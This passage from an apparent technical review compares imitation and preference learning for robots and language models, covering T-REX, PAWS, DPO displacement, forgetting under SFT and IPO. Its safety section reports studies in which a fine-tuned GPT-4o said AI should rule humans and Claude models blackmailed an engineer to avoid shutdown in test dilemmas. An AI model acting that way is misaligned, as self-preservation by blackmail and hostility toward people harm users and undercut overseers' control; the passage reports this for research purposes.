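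Two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robotic hand, needed both expert trajectories and comparisons. Methods that used only expert trajectories failed on both tasks, and T-REX, which used only rankings, couldn't reach near-expert performance. Combining the two solved both tasks with a few expert trajectories and a ranking of about ten others. The ranking came from the true reward, but on the door task the method still worked when the ranking had 60% noise.

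### A surgical robot

*Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applied T-REX to a robot that uses heat to cut tissue. In one simulated task, the robot had to touch two small spheres in any order. In the other, it had to find the point where a flap of tissue was attached from how the flap deformed. A program generated 900 poor trajectories for the first task and 1,800 for the second, and a formula decided which trajectory in each pair was better.

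Karimi and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of behaviour cloning. One copied the preferred trajectory from every pair, one copied the top 20% of the poor trajectories, and one copied as many expert demonstrations as there were poor trajectories. Their comparison-based method succeeded about 80% of the time on both tasks. Reinforcement learning on the true reward succeeded 85% of the time on one task and almost 90% on the other, so more labels could have added little. They report that their method improved on cloning the expert demonstrations by 64% on the spheres and 45% on the tissue.

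Reaching 80% took 6,525 comparisons for the spheres but only 815 for the tissue. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person would need five to nine hours for the first task and about an hour for the second. The reward model didn't have to be very accurate. With 815 comparisons on the tissue task, it predicted only 76% of new labels correctly.

This result favours comparisons, but the type of data wasn't the only difference between the policies. The policy trained on comparisons also practised with 450 simulated robots in parallel, while the cloned policies only copied demonstrations. An imitator that practised, like the one in the ranking game, might have done much better than the cloned policies with so many expert demonstrations.

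The researchers then moved the trained policy to a real robot cutting beef muscle. The policy generated 200 trajectories, the reward model scored them, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one (best-of-n with n = 200). The robot succeeded in five of seven trials. In the other two, it stopped just short of the attachment point, apparently because the real tissue looked different from the simulated tissue.

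### Fifty comparisons and no practice

Many developers have recorded trajectories but no simulator. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) tested this case on ten simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. They did not let the learner practise. The recordings came from four policies that ranged from poor to expert, and each method learned from either 50 or 500 comparisons between 64-step segments. The table gives the average success rate over the ten tasks.

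| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| IPL | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| CPL+KL | 42.1% | 67.3% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS (two versions) | 50.8% and 51.6% | 78.3% and 78.2% |

With 50 comparisons, three preference methods, IPL and two versions of CPL, scored lower than behaviour cloning. All three, like DPO, avoid training a separate reward model. Judging by the reported margins of error, chance could just about explain a difference of about three points between two averages. The two versions of CPL were therefore probably worse than cloning, but IPL was about equal to it. With 500 comparisons, every method in the table beat cloning.

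Taranovic and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to how most methods use the labels. A label applies to a whole segment, so it constrains only the sum of the scores a model gives the individual steps. If three steps should total 3, scores of 1, 1 and 1 fit as well as 5, −1 and −1. Many methods then train the policy on the individual scores, which may be close to arbitrary.

PAWS uses only the totals. It first trains a model on the comparisons to give every segment a total score, $A(\tau)$. It then trains the policy to imitate all the segments, with each one weighted by

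$$w(\tau) = e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

Every action in a segment gets the same weight, so the policy step is still behaviour cloning, and the comparisons only determine how much each segment counts. A very large $\lambda$ gives all segments nearly equal weight, which amounts to copying everything. A $\lambda$ close to zero puts almost all the weight on the segment with the highest score, which amounts to copying one good trajectory.

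To choose $\lambda$, the software calculates the effective number of segments, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is ten if ten segments share all the weight equally. The main experiments on these tasks set this number to 10% of the data. On three of the tasks, 10% was best with 500 comparisons, but a substantially larger share worked better with 50. With few comparisons, the model can't reliably identify the best segments, so copying more segments is safer.

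With 50 comparisons, replacing the totals with scores for individual steps lowered the average success rate from about 51% to 40–44%, below that of plain cloning. But PAWS relies on behaviour quality staying fairly constant within a segment, which it did here because each segment came from a single policy. A segment that mixed good and bad actions would be harder to use.

With 50 comparisons, cloning did better than PAWS at opening drawers, pulling a lever and inserting a peg. PAWS did better in a test with human labels, in which ten people each made 50 comparisons for two of the tasks. It succeeded 56 to 57% of the time at pressing a button, compared with 45% for cloning, and 82 to 86% of the time at opening a door, compared with 74%.

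The original test of CPL used far more labels. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) trained it on 10,000 comparisons for six manipulation tasks, again without practice. Averaged over the tasks, CPL succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 51% for a policy that copied all the segments and then only the preferred ones. Copying the top 5% of trajectories according to the true reward gave 49%. The policies that generated the data had themselves succeeded about half the time, so even a perfect choice of trajectories to copy brought no clear improvement.

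### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model acts by writing commands, such as a search in an online shop, and reading the responses. Its actions are text, so it avoids the difficulties of continuous actions. But like a robot, it can make a mistake that leads to a situation no demonstration covers.

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined imitation with preference learning for such agents. The researchers first fine-tuned an agent on successful expert trajectories. The agent then attempted the training tasks, and the researchers paired each failed attempt with the expert's successful trajectory for the same task. They trained the agent on these pairs with DPO and could repeat the cycle with new failures. No person had to label the pairs, because the environment scored each attempt.

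The method beat imitation alone on simulated shopping, household tasks and science experiments. On versions of the science tasks that weren't in the training data, the average score rose from about 53 to 65 out of 100. The expert data was the same in both cases, so the gain came from also training the agent on its own failures. Pang and colleagues' 2026 web-search agent also learned by imitation and from its own attempts, but it used numerical scores instead of pairs.

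### Where the domains agree and clash

Comparisons teach a policy little when none of its behaviour is good enough to prefer. This happened in Montezuma's Revenge, and it resembles the cold-start problem that Raghavendra and colleagues found in language models. A small number of demonstrations helped a great deal in both domains. Hejna and colleagues also found that CPL tends to work better after an initial stage of behaviour cloning.

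Copying only the preferred examples in mediocre data also gave disappointing results for both robots and language models. Robots that copied preferred segments did about as well as the policies that produced those segments. Geng and colleagues' language models got worse when they copied answers from weaker models but improved slightly when they learned from pairs of such answers.

Whether comparisons can work without demonstrations depends on the domain. Simulated robots learned to run from scratch with 700 comparisons, whereas 10,000 comparisons barely improved a base language model's mathematics. One likely reason is that even an untrained robot sometimes moves forward a little, so early comparisons can already favour forward movement. The robots also practised throughout training and received new labels as they improved, while the language model learned from a fixed set of pairs.

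Comparisons also seem to overtake imitation with fewer labels in the robot experiments than in language models. Two of the five preference methods compared with PAWS were already slightly ahead of cloning with 50 comparisons, and the other three overtook it somewhere between 50 and 500. For language models, the figure was about 1,000. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Raghavendra and colleagues spent each unit of their budget on either a demonstration or a comparison. The robot experiments added comparisons to existing trajectories, so cloning didn't lose any data as the number of comparisons rose. The robot results therefore can't settle the choice for a developer who must pay for each demonstration, but they are more relevant than the language-model results to someone with a large archive of mixed recordings.

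## What goes wrong when a policy imitates one or a few examples?

A policy that imitates a few examples can memorise them, copy details that had nothing to do with their success, lose variety, or get worse at other tasks. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports that four language models all got worse at mathematics after being fine-tuned on 600 correct solutions to a single problem. Reinforcement learning on the same problem made models better. Varying the prompts and solutions prevents some of the damage, but a developer may not notice the damage because tests that resemble the examples often miss it.

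### Memorising what never varies

With one demonstration, a policy minimises the SFT loss by reciting it. A policy trained on thousands can't recite them all so easily, but it can still memorise whatever they have in common. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by imitation did well on the training task but often failed when the instructions or images changed. Models further trained with reinforcement learning handled these changes better.

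Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the experiment to find out what the imitating models had memorised. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 3,981 positions from small grids, each labelled with the correct move (up, down, left or right). The model then solved 98% of similar puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1 for up and 2 for down.

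The researchers then changed the software to accept only the original words, while the prompt still asked for numbers. The Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but was not following the instruction to use numbers. Every training prompt had named the moves in the same way, so the model could reach a low loss without using that part of the prompt.

Lin and colleagues fixed this by varying the prompts. For each training example, they replaced the four names with random words and defined those words in the prompt. The Qwen model then solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names and 91% of those with the usual names. Software can rewrite prompts this way without new demonstrations, but someone has to know which parts to vary.

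Ten demonstrations will have much more in common by accident than a larger set would. If ten letters from a solicitor all concern flats in London, the model can learn to cite the law that applies there without using the address in the prompt. It may then cite the same law for a flat in Edinburgh.

### Harder tasks and worked reasoning

Varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles, which required demonstrations that included the reasoning behind each move. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in Sokoban.

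| Training | Similar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Moves only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

The other task was a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. When the cards included numbers larger than any in training, the Qwen model succeeded 2% of the time after copying answers alone and 80% of the time after copying worked reasoning. Combining worked reasoning with varied prompts did better than reinforcement learning in nearly every test. The exception was the Llama model playing with a fifth card, which succeeded 37% of the time after reinforcement learning and 23% after the combined method.

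These results are good evidence that fixed prompts caused most of the collapse that Chu and colleagues saw, but weaker evidence that imitation can match reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from another Qwen model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, and its wrong answers were filtered out, so the imitating models were copying the results of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs in the comparison were also sometimes poor. The Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, and none of the runs used varied prompts.

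Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that had already been through SFT, so they compared imitation alone with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Their results support adding reinforcement learning, but they don't show that a developer could do without the demonstrations. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models without any SFT received little or no reward.

### Copying the wrong cue

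A policy can also rely on something that does vary and that predicts the demonstrator's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving network whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, if the light is on in one frame, the driver is nearly always still braking in the next. The network can therefore learn to brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in the road. When the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a network that waits for the light never starts braking.

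Ordinary checks would miss this. Suppose a ten-minute recording at ten frames per second includes 20 stops. A network that copies the light is wrong for one frame when the driver presses the pedal and one frame when the driver releases it. It makes 40 errors in 6,000 frames, so it is 99.3% accurate, but a car it controlled would never stop. Testing on other recordings of the same driver wouldn't reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking equally well in those.

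*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as a hidden common cause because it leads to both the braking and the light. A developer could test whether the light causes the braking by switching the light on and off by hand and watching whether the driver responds, but recordings alone don't include that experiment.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by showing the network the demonstrator's previous action. In Pong, for example, they printed it as a number in the corner of the screen. The network with the number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't seen, but it played worse. In the tasks overall, networks that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did, so this problem is worse when data is scarce.

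They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which some networks received the car's recent path as input and others didn't.

| | Could see the recent path | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The margins of error on interventions and collisions are wide, but the difference is in the same direction on all three measures of driving and in the opposite direction on prediction error.

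To fix this, the researchers trained one network that works with any subset of its inputs hidden, then looked for the right subset to use. They either let the network drive with different subsets and compared the rewards, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagreed. Both methods need more than the original demonstrations. The number of subsets also grows exponentially, which *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) criticises: $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets, or about a million for 20 inputs. If the developer already suspects the light, covering the dashboard is much less work. Comparisons can also teach wrong cues, even in large numbers, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022).

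### Faulty steps in correct answers

A language model's own successful answers can contain misleading steps. A solution that multiplies 2 by 2 when it should add 2 and 2 still gets 4, and a test that checks only the final answer will accept it. SFT on that solution then makes the mistaken multiplication more likely, along with every other step.

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions after first training it on solutions from stronger models. This doubled the benefit the model got from the same set of problems, but it could also reinforce faulty steps. When it did, adding more correct solutions stopped helping or made the model worse.

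Training on incorrect solutions helped undo this, provided the faulty steps could be identified. The researchers estimated the value of each step from how often the model reached the right answer after it. Training on the contrast between higher-value and lower-value steps worked about as well as training on only correct solutions with eight times as much synthetic data. Marking a whole solution as bad would be cruder, because a wrong solution can contain many good steps.

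### Losing variety

SFT also makes a policy's outputs more alike. Researchers track this with entropy, which falls as a policy concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on long mathematical solutions for about ten passes. Entropy fell markedly after each pass, which suggests that the models were starting to memorise the solutions.

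Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both rely on differences between attempts. If a policy gives eight nearly identical answers to a prompt, there is no better one to copy and no useful comparison to make. This lack of variety may not matter to a developer who only needs one good answer.

One remedy is to train on fewer of the tokens. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) changes tokens in a solution to find which ones its correctness depends on, and trains only on those. This gave higher accuracy than ordinary SFT across eleven mathematics benchmarks and a wider range of good solutions. That fits the argument that many of the bits in a demonstration are incidental, and that copying them reduces variety without adding much skill.

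### Forgetting other skills

The same training can damage abilities that the demonstrations don't use. Zhu and colleagues measured mathematical ability with six benchmarks and instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 38.0 | 73.9 |
| Qwen, SFT | 48.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen, SFT with a KL penalty | 47.1 | 55.4 |
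| Qwen, proximal SFT | 47.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama, before training | 20.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama, SFT | 36.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama, SFT with a KL penalty | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Llama, proximal SFT | 35.9 | 69.8 |

SFT cut the Llama model's score for following instructions by more than half. But both models improved on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

Proximal SFT, the researchers' own method, stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than in a recent copy of the policy. The copy is updated during training, so the policy can still change a lot in small steps. This prevented most of the forgetting, though mathematics scores were about one point lower. When training began with ordinary SFT, however, instruction-following scores fell to 55.1 for Qwen and 33.1 for Llama. A short period of unrestricted imitation was apparently enough to cause the forgetting, and the Proximal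 SFT that followed didn't reverse it.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, SFT causes more forgetting, and forgetting increases with how far the policy's behaviour shifts as it learns the new task. Reinforcement learning keeps the shift smaller because the policy trains on its own outputs. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that training on fresh answers from the model itself did less harm than training on answers from a stronger model. But the size of the shift can't be the only thing a developer needs to control, or the KL penalty in the table should have helped more. The researchers report only one penalty strength, though, so a stronger penalty might have worked.

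A small dataset can even lower scores on the task it is meant to teach. In *One-Token Rollout*, Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on 5,000 mathematical solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks rose for four of the models but fell from 39.1 to 37.0 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Part of that drop may come from how the models were tested, because on two of the benchmarks only the models that had not been fine-tuned got worked examples in their prompts.

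Comparing the fine-tuned models with each other avoids this problem. At each position in a solution, Ming and colleagues sampled 256 tokens from the model and raised the demonstrated token's probability only in proportion to how often it came up, while slightly lowering the probability of the others. Their method beat SFT on average for all five models, by 1 to 9 points. The weighting resembles DFT's, so the method should also be poor at teaching facts that the model would almost never produce itself.

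### Reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem

Given this, the best-known result with a single example looks surprising. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on one problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%.

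When the researchers trained the model on a single problem, 12 of the 14 problems they tried raised its MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the dataset and one so hard that the model hardly ever earned a reward.

One of the successful problems asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model already gave the correct answer, 12.7, in more than half of 128 attempts, and its main difficulty was the last step, a cube root. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8, but training on the correct answer instead made little difference. This problem seems unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics.

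Much of the improvement came from learning to present answers properly. Before training, the model often repeated itself at the end of a solution or failed to put its answer where the marking software could read it. The researchers tried rewarding any answer the software could read, right or wrong. With the sail problem, this alone raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%, about four-fifths of the gain from rewarding correct answers, which raised it to 72.8%.

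The reported scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks. That can't explain a gain of 37 points, but it makes small differences between training on one problem and training on 1,209 hard to interpret.

### SFT and critiques on the same problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues used the sail problem to add the SFT comparison missing from the original experiment. They had seven commercial models write 700 solutions and kept 600 correct ones for SFT. They also tested critique fine-tuning, in which the model learns to assess a solution instead of writing one. For this, they collected 100 solutions, good and bad, from ten models, had the seven commercial models critique each one, and kept 600 critiques after filtering.

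The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | not tested | 36.0 |

The reinforcement learning scores come from the earlier paper, which measured the 7-billion-parameter model at 22.4 before training rather than 27.3, so a two-point lead for critiques over reinforcement learning means little. But the gap between either method and SFT on the Qwen mathematics models is far too large for this difference in baselines to explain.

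It's less clear that SFT failed because it had only one problem. When the researchers fine-tuned the same models on about 40,900 examples, two still scored below where they started and the other two gained less than two points. The training settings may also have hurt SFT's results. The researchers saved each model every ten steps and kept the version that did best on separate validation problems. With the batches of 512 they describe, the first saved version would already have gone through the 600 solutions more than eight times, so a model that improved on the first pass and then got worse would have looked like a failure.

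SFT on one example helped slightly elsewhere. For each of three kinds of logic puzzle, training the 7-billion-parameter model to copy solutions to one puzzle raised its accuracy on that kind by 2.5 to 4.2 points. Training it on critiques of solutions to one puzzle raised accuracy by 11.5 to 19.2 points.

Critiques may help because the same problem appears with many different mistakes, so memorising one text doesn't help the model much. In support of this, the average score was 42.2 when the 100 solutions came from ten models, but 37.6 or 38.7, depending on the model, when they all came from one. The critiques don't have to be accurate. One published example approves an incorrect wind speed of 12 after miscalculating the check that should have exposed the mistake.

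*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), the original paper on the method, uses larger datasets and reports a lead of 4 to 10% over SFT in mathematics. Wang, Nie and colleagues found mixed results on models that were already strong at reasoning, so critiques seem to draw out abilities that a less polished model has but doesn't use reliably.

### Why many attempts at one problem are not one trajectory

"One training example" in these papers means one problem. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the software copied the problem 128 times for each step, and the model made eight attempts at each copy. This produced 1,024 trajectories per step, or about two million over 2,000 steps, each with its own reward. Using one problem reduced the number of problems and answers the developer needed, but not the amount of computation. One run for the 7-billion-parameter model took over 120 GPU-hours, compared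 with about five for critique fine-tuning.

The attempts also include failures, which a single good trajectory can't provide. The training algorithm, GRPO, provides no learning signal when all eight attempts in a group are correct. Before step 100, the model was already solving its training problem nearly every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to a term in the loss that rewards variety, which kept the model trying new approaches and occasionally getting the answer wrong. Without that term, progress slowed after about step 150.

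The model eventually memorised the sail problem, but only after about 1.4 million attempts. By step 1,860, its reasoning on that problem was a jumble of languages that contained the correct calculation. The model still wrote normal solutions to other problems and scored 74% on MATH500.

One test comes close to using a single trajectory. The sail problem and one solution, written by the model itself, were put into the prompt, with no training. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 22.4% to 37.4%, most of the way to the 40.2% it reached through reinforcement learning. The smaller model's average rose from 17.6% to 25.5%, compared with 35.0% after training. A developer with one good trajectory should therefore try putting it in the prompt before training on it, since a prompt can't make the model forget anything.

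### Effects on character and safety

Training on a narrow set of examples can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without saying so. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. For example, it said that AI should rule over humans.

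The same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class, so the effect can't come from the code alone. It depends on what the examples suggest about the assistant who wrote it. Models trained on only 500 different examples also misbehaved less, even with the same number of training steps. In this case, more varied demonstrations helped an unwanted trait to spread, just as they help a useful skill.

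Training on good examples can also change a policy too little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. After the researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant doing the right thing in similar dilemmas, the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

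Training on cases so close to the test didn't improve the model's results on automated audits, which cover many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the developer loses a warning sign while the underlying problem remains. In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations improved the model's score on the dilemma test as much as training on 85 million tokens of the close imitations, and the model also did better on an audit.

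Besides covering different subject matter, the advice used answers that Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly lower than before training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of situation. All of these results come from one company's tests of its own models.

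What a model learns from demonstrations also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how an assistant ought to behave, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. The demonstrations fitted more than one set of values, so two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

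### Stopping early and mixing in other data

Early stopping, which is part of DITTO, is the easiest way to protect against memorising. On puzzles where Lin and colleagues had renamed the moves, success usually rose briefly during training and then fell to almost nothing. Success on ordinary puzzles stayed high, so a developer who tracked only those would have stopped training too late.

With few examples, it's hard to decide when to stop training. Setting aside two of seven demonstrations for testing removes more than a quarter of the training data and still gives a very noisy measure. The brake light example also shows that low error on held-out demonstrations can be misleading. It's safer to test the policy on a few tasks that deliberately differ from the demonstrations, such as writing a letter about a different city. This requires prompts and someone to judge the results, but no more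 demonstrations.

Mixing in general data is the usual protection against forgetting, though the best evidence for it comes from reinforcement learning rather than SFT. While training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added updates on the ordinary text used in pre-training. This greatly reduced the drop in performance on public language benchmarks, and contractors liked the answers just as much. This should also work for SFT on a few demonstrations, but the right proportion of general text is uncertain, since too little may not prevent forgetting and too much may leave the demonstrations with hardly any effect.

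Anthropic's experience suggests that variety in training is useful even when it looks irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to some of their safety training, although the tasks never required the tools. The model then improved slightly faster on the dilemma tests, which do require tool use.

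## What goes wrong when the comparisons cover too little?

A policy can agree with every comparison in its training data and still behave badly. DPO can move probability to answers that nobody compared, and a reward model can give its highest scores to behaviour unlike anything in the data. More labels don't help if they keep covering the same situations. The 28 pairs among eight answers to one prompt hold only 15.3 bits and give no information about a ninth answer. Doing this for 100 prompts yields 2,800 labels but at most 1,530 bits. One comparison on each of 2,800 prompts could hold up to 2,800 bits and would cover 28 times as many situations.

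### One label and three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the only label is that A is better than B. The table shows the reference model and two policies that training might produce, with $\beta = 1$.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| Mostly A | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| Mostly C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.017 |

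Both new policies make A 100 times as likely as B, up from 1.67 times. The odds have grown by a factor of 60, so the loss for each policy is $-\log(60/61)$, or 0.017. But one of them answers C 99% of the time. That policy would be ideal if C's reward were 5.5 higher than A's, and there is no evidence for this because nobody has judged C.

The KL penalty in the original goal does distinguish the two policies. The divergence from the reference model is 0.64 for the policy that mostly answers A and 1.54 for the other. DPO's loss, however, uses the reference model only through its probabilities for the two answers in the pair.

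This outcome can happen when the loss is low, but it doesn't have to. If the policy stored a separate score for each answer, a DPO step would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. When the loss reached 0.017, the policy would answer A 94% of the time and C 5%. A neural network doesn't store separate scores, so widening the gap between A and B also changes C's score.

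### Preferred answers that become less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens even in a tiny experiment. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of single-token answers. The table gives the preferred token's probability before and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs.

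| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | After | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to tokens with the same meaning as the preferred one. In the other rows, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

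In their explanation, a network represents the prompt as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token as another list. A token scores higher the more closely its list matches the hidden embedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. As a made-up example, suppose each list has one number, which measures how negative a token is: 1 for No, 2 for Never and −2 for Yes. If No is preferred to Never, the difference is −1, so a step of size 1 lowers the hidden embedding by 1. The score of No then falls by 1, Never falls by 2 and Yes rises by 2. If their probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they become about 0.25, 0.03 and 0.72. The odds of No against Never have improved, as intended, but the policy now usually outputs Yes.

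Training on pairs of similar answers is therefore more likely to lower the preferred answer's probability. Pal and colleagues, who also reported this fall in 2024, had attributed it to pairs that differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits didn't predict the fall for longer answers, but a similarity score based on the hidden embeddings did. When they trained models on subsets of 512 pairs, the preferred answers lost the most probability in the subsets with the highest similarity scores and gained probability in those with the lowest.

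Training on preferences can weaken the behavior it is meant to strengthen. In one experiment, researchers tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per request from each model and marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs compared one refusal with another. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. These rates are for the training requests, and refusals fell about as much on new ones.

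Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall in refusals that occurred with the full set. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answers, as Pal and colleagues had proposed, also prevented the fall, but refusals rose less than with the filtered data.

### How common the problem is, and later fixes

DPO has improved many chat models, so Razin and colleagues think the displaced probability often goes to answers that are just as good. Tasks with few correct answers, such as mathematics and reasoning problems, are riskier because most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO lowered performance on these tasks.

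Researchers were still proposing fixes in 2026. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the fall in the preferred answers' probability to a few tokens whose probability collapses. It adds a loss term that keeps the preferred answers' probability about level under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the measure of distance from the reference model.

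*ACPO* (2026) tracked the problem in models that take both images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred answers rose at first, then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to about −25. A value of +2 means the preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference model, so DPO had lost only part of its early gain. The method in *ACPO* keeps the reward of the preferred answers steady and mainly changes that of the rejected ones.

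These fixes protect the answers in the data but can't show whether an answer outside the data is good. Lambert notes that the practical effect of displacement isn't well understood.

### Labels that never disagree

The coefficient $\beta$ is supposed to control how far the policy moves from the reference model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that $\beta$ loses this control when all the labels for a pair agree. Under Bradley–Terry, response A can beat response B every time only if A's reward is infinitely higher. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e^{\text{reward difference}/\beta}$. This factor is then infinite however large $\beta$ is, so B's probability goes to zero.

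Small datasets can produce unanimous labels by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A 51% of the time. If each pair gets only one label, every pair is unanimous. A separate reward model gives some protection against the effects of this, because developers regularise it, which keeps its rewards finite.

The researchers' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the margin a target instead of rewarding ever larger ones. In the notation used earlier for DPO, and leaving out a constant factor, its loss is

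$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \left(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Under IPO, the odds of the preferred answer should stop growing once they have increased by a factor of $e^5$, or 148, when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by a factor of 1.65 when $\beta$ is 1. If the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 and answer A always wins, IPO trains the policy to give A a probability of 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.62 when $\beta$ is 1, while DPO pushes that probability toward 1 in both cases.

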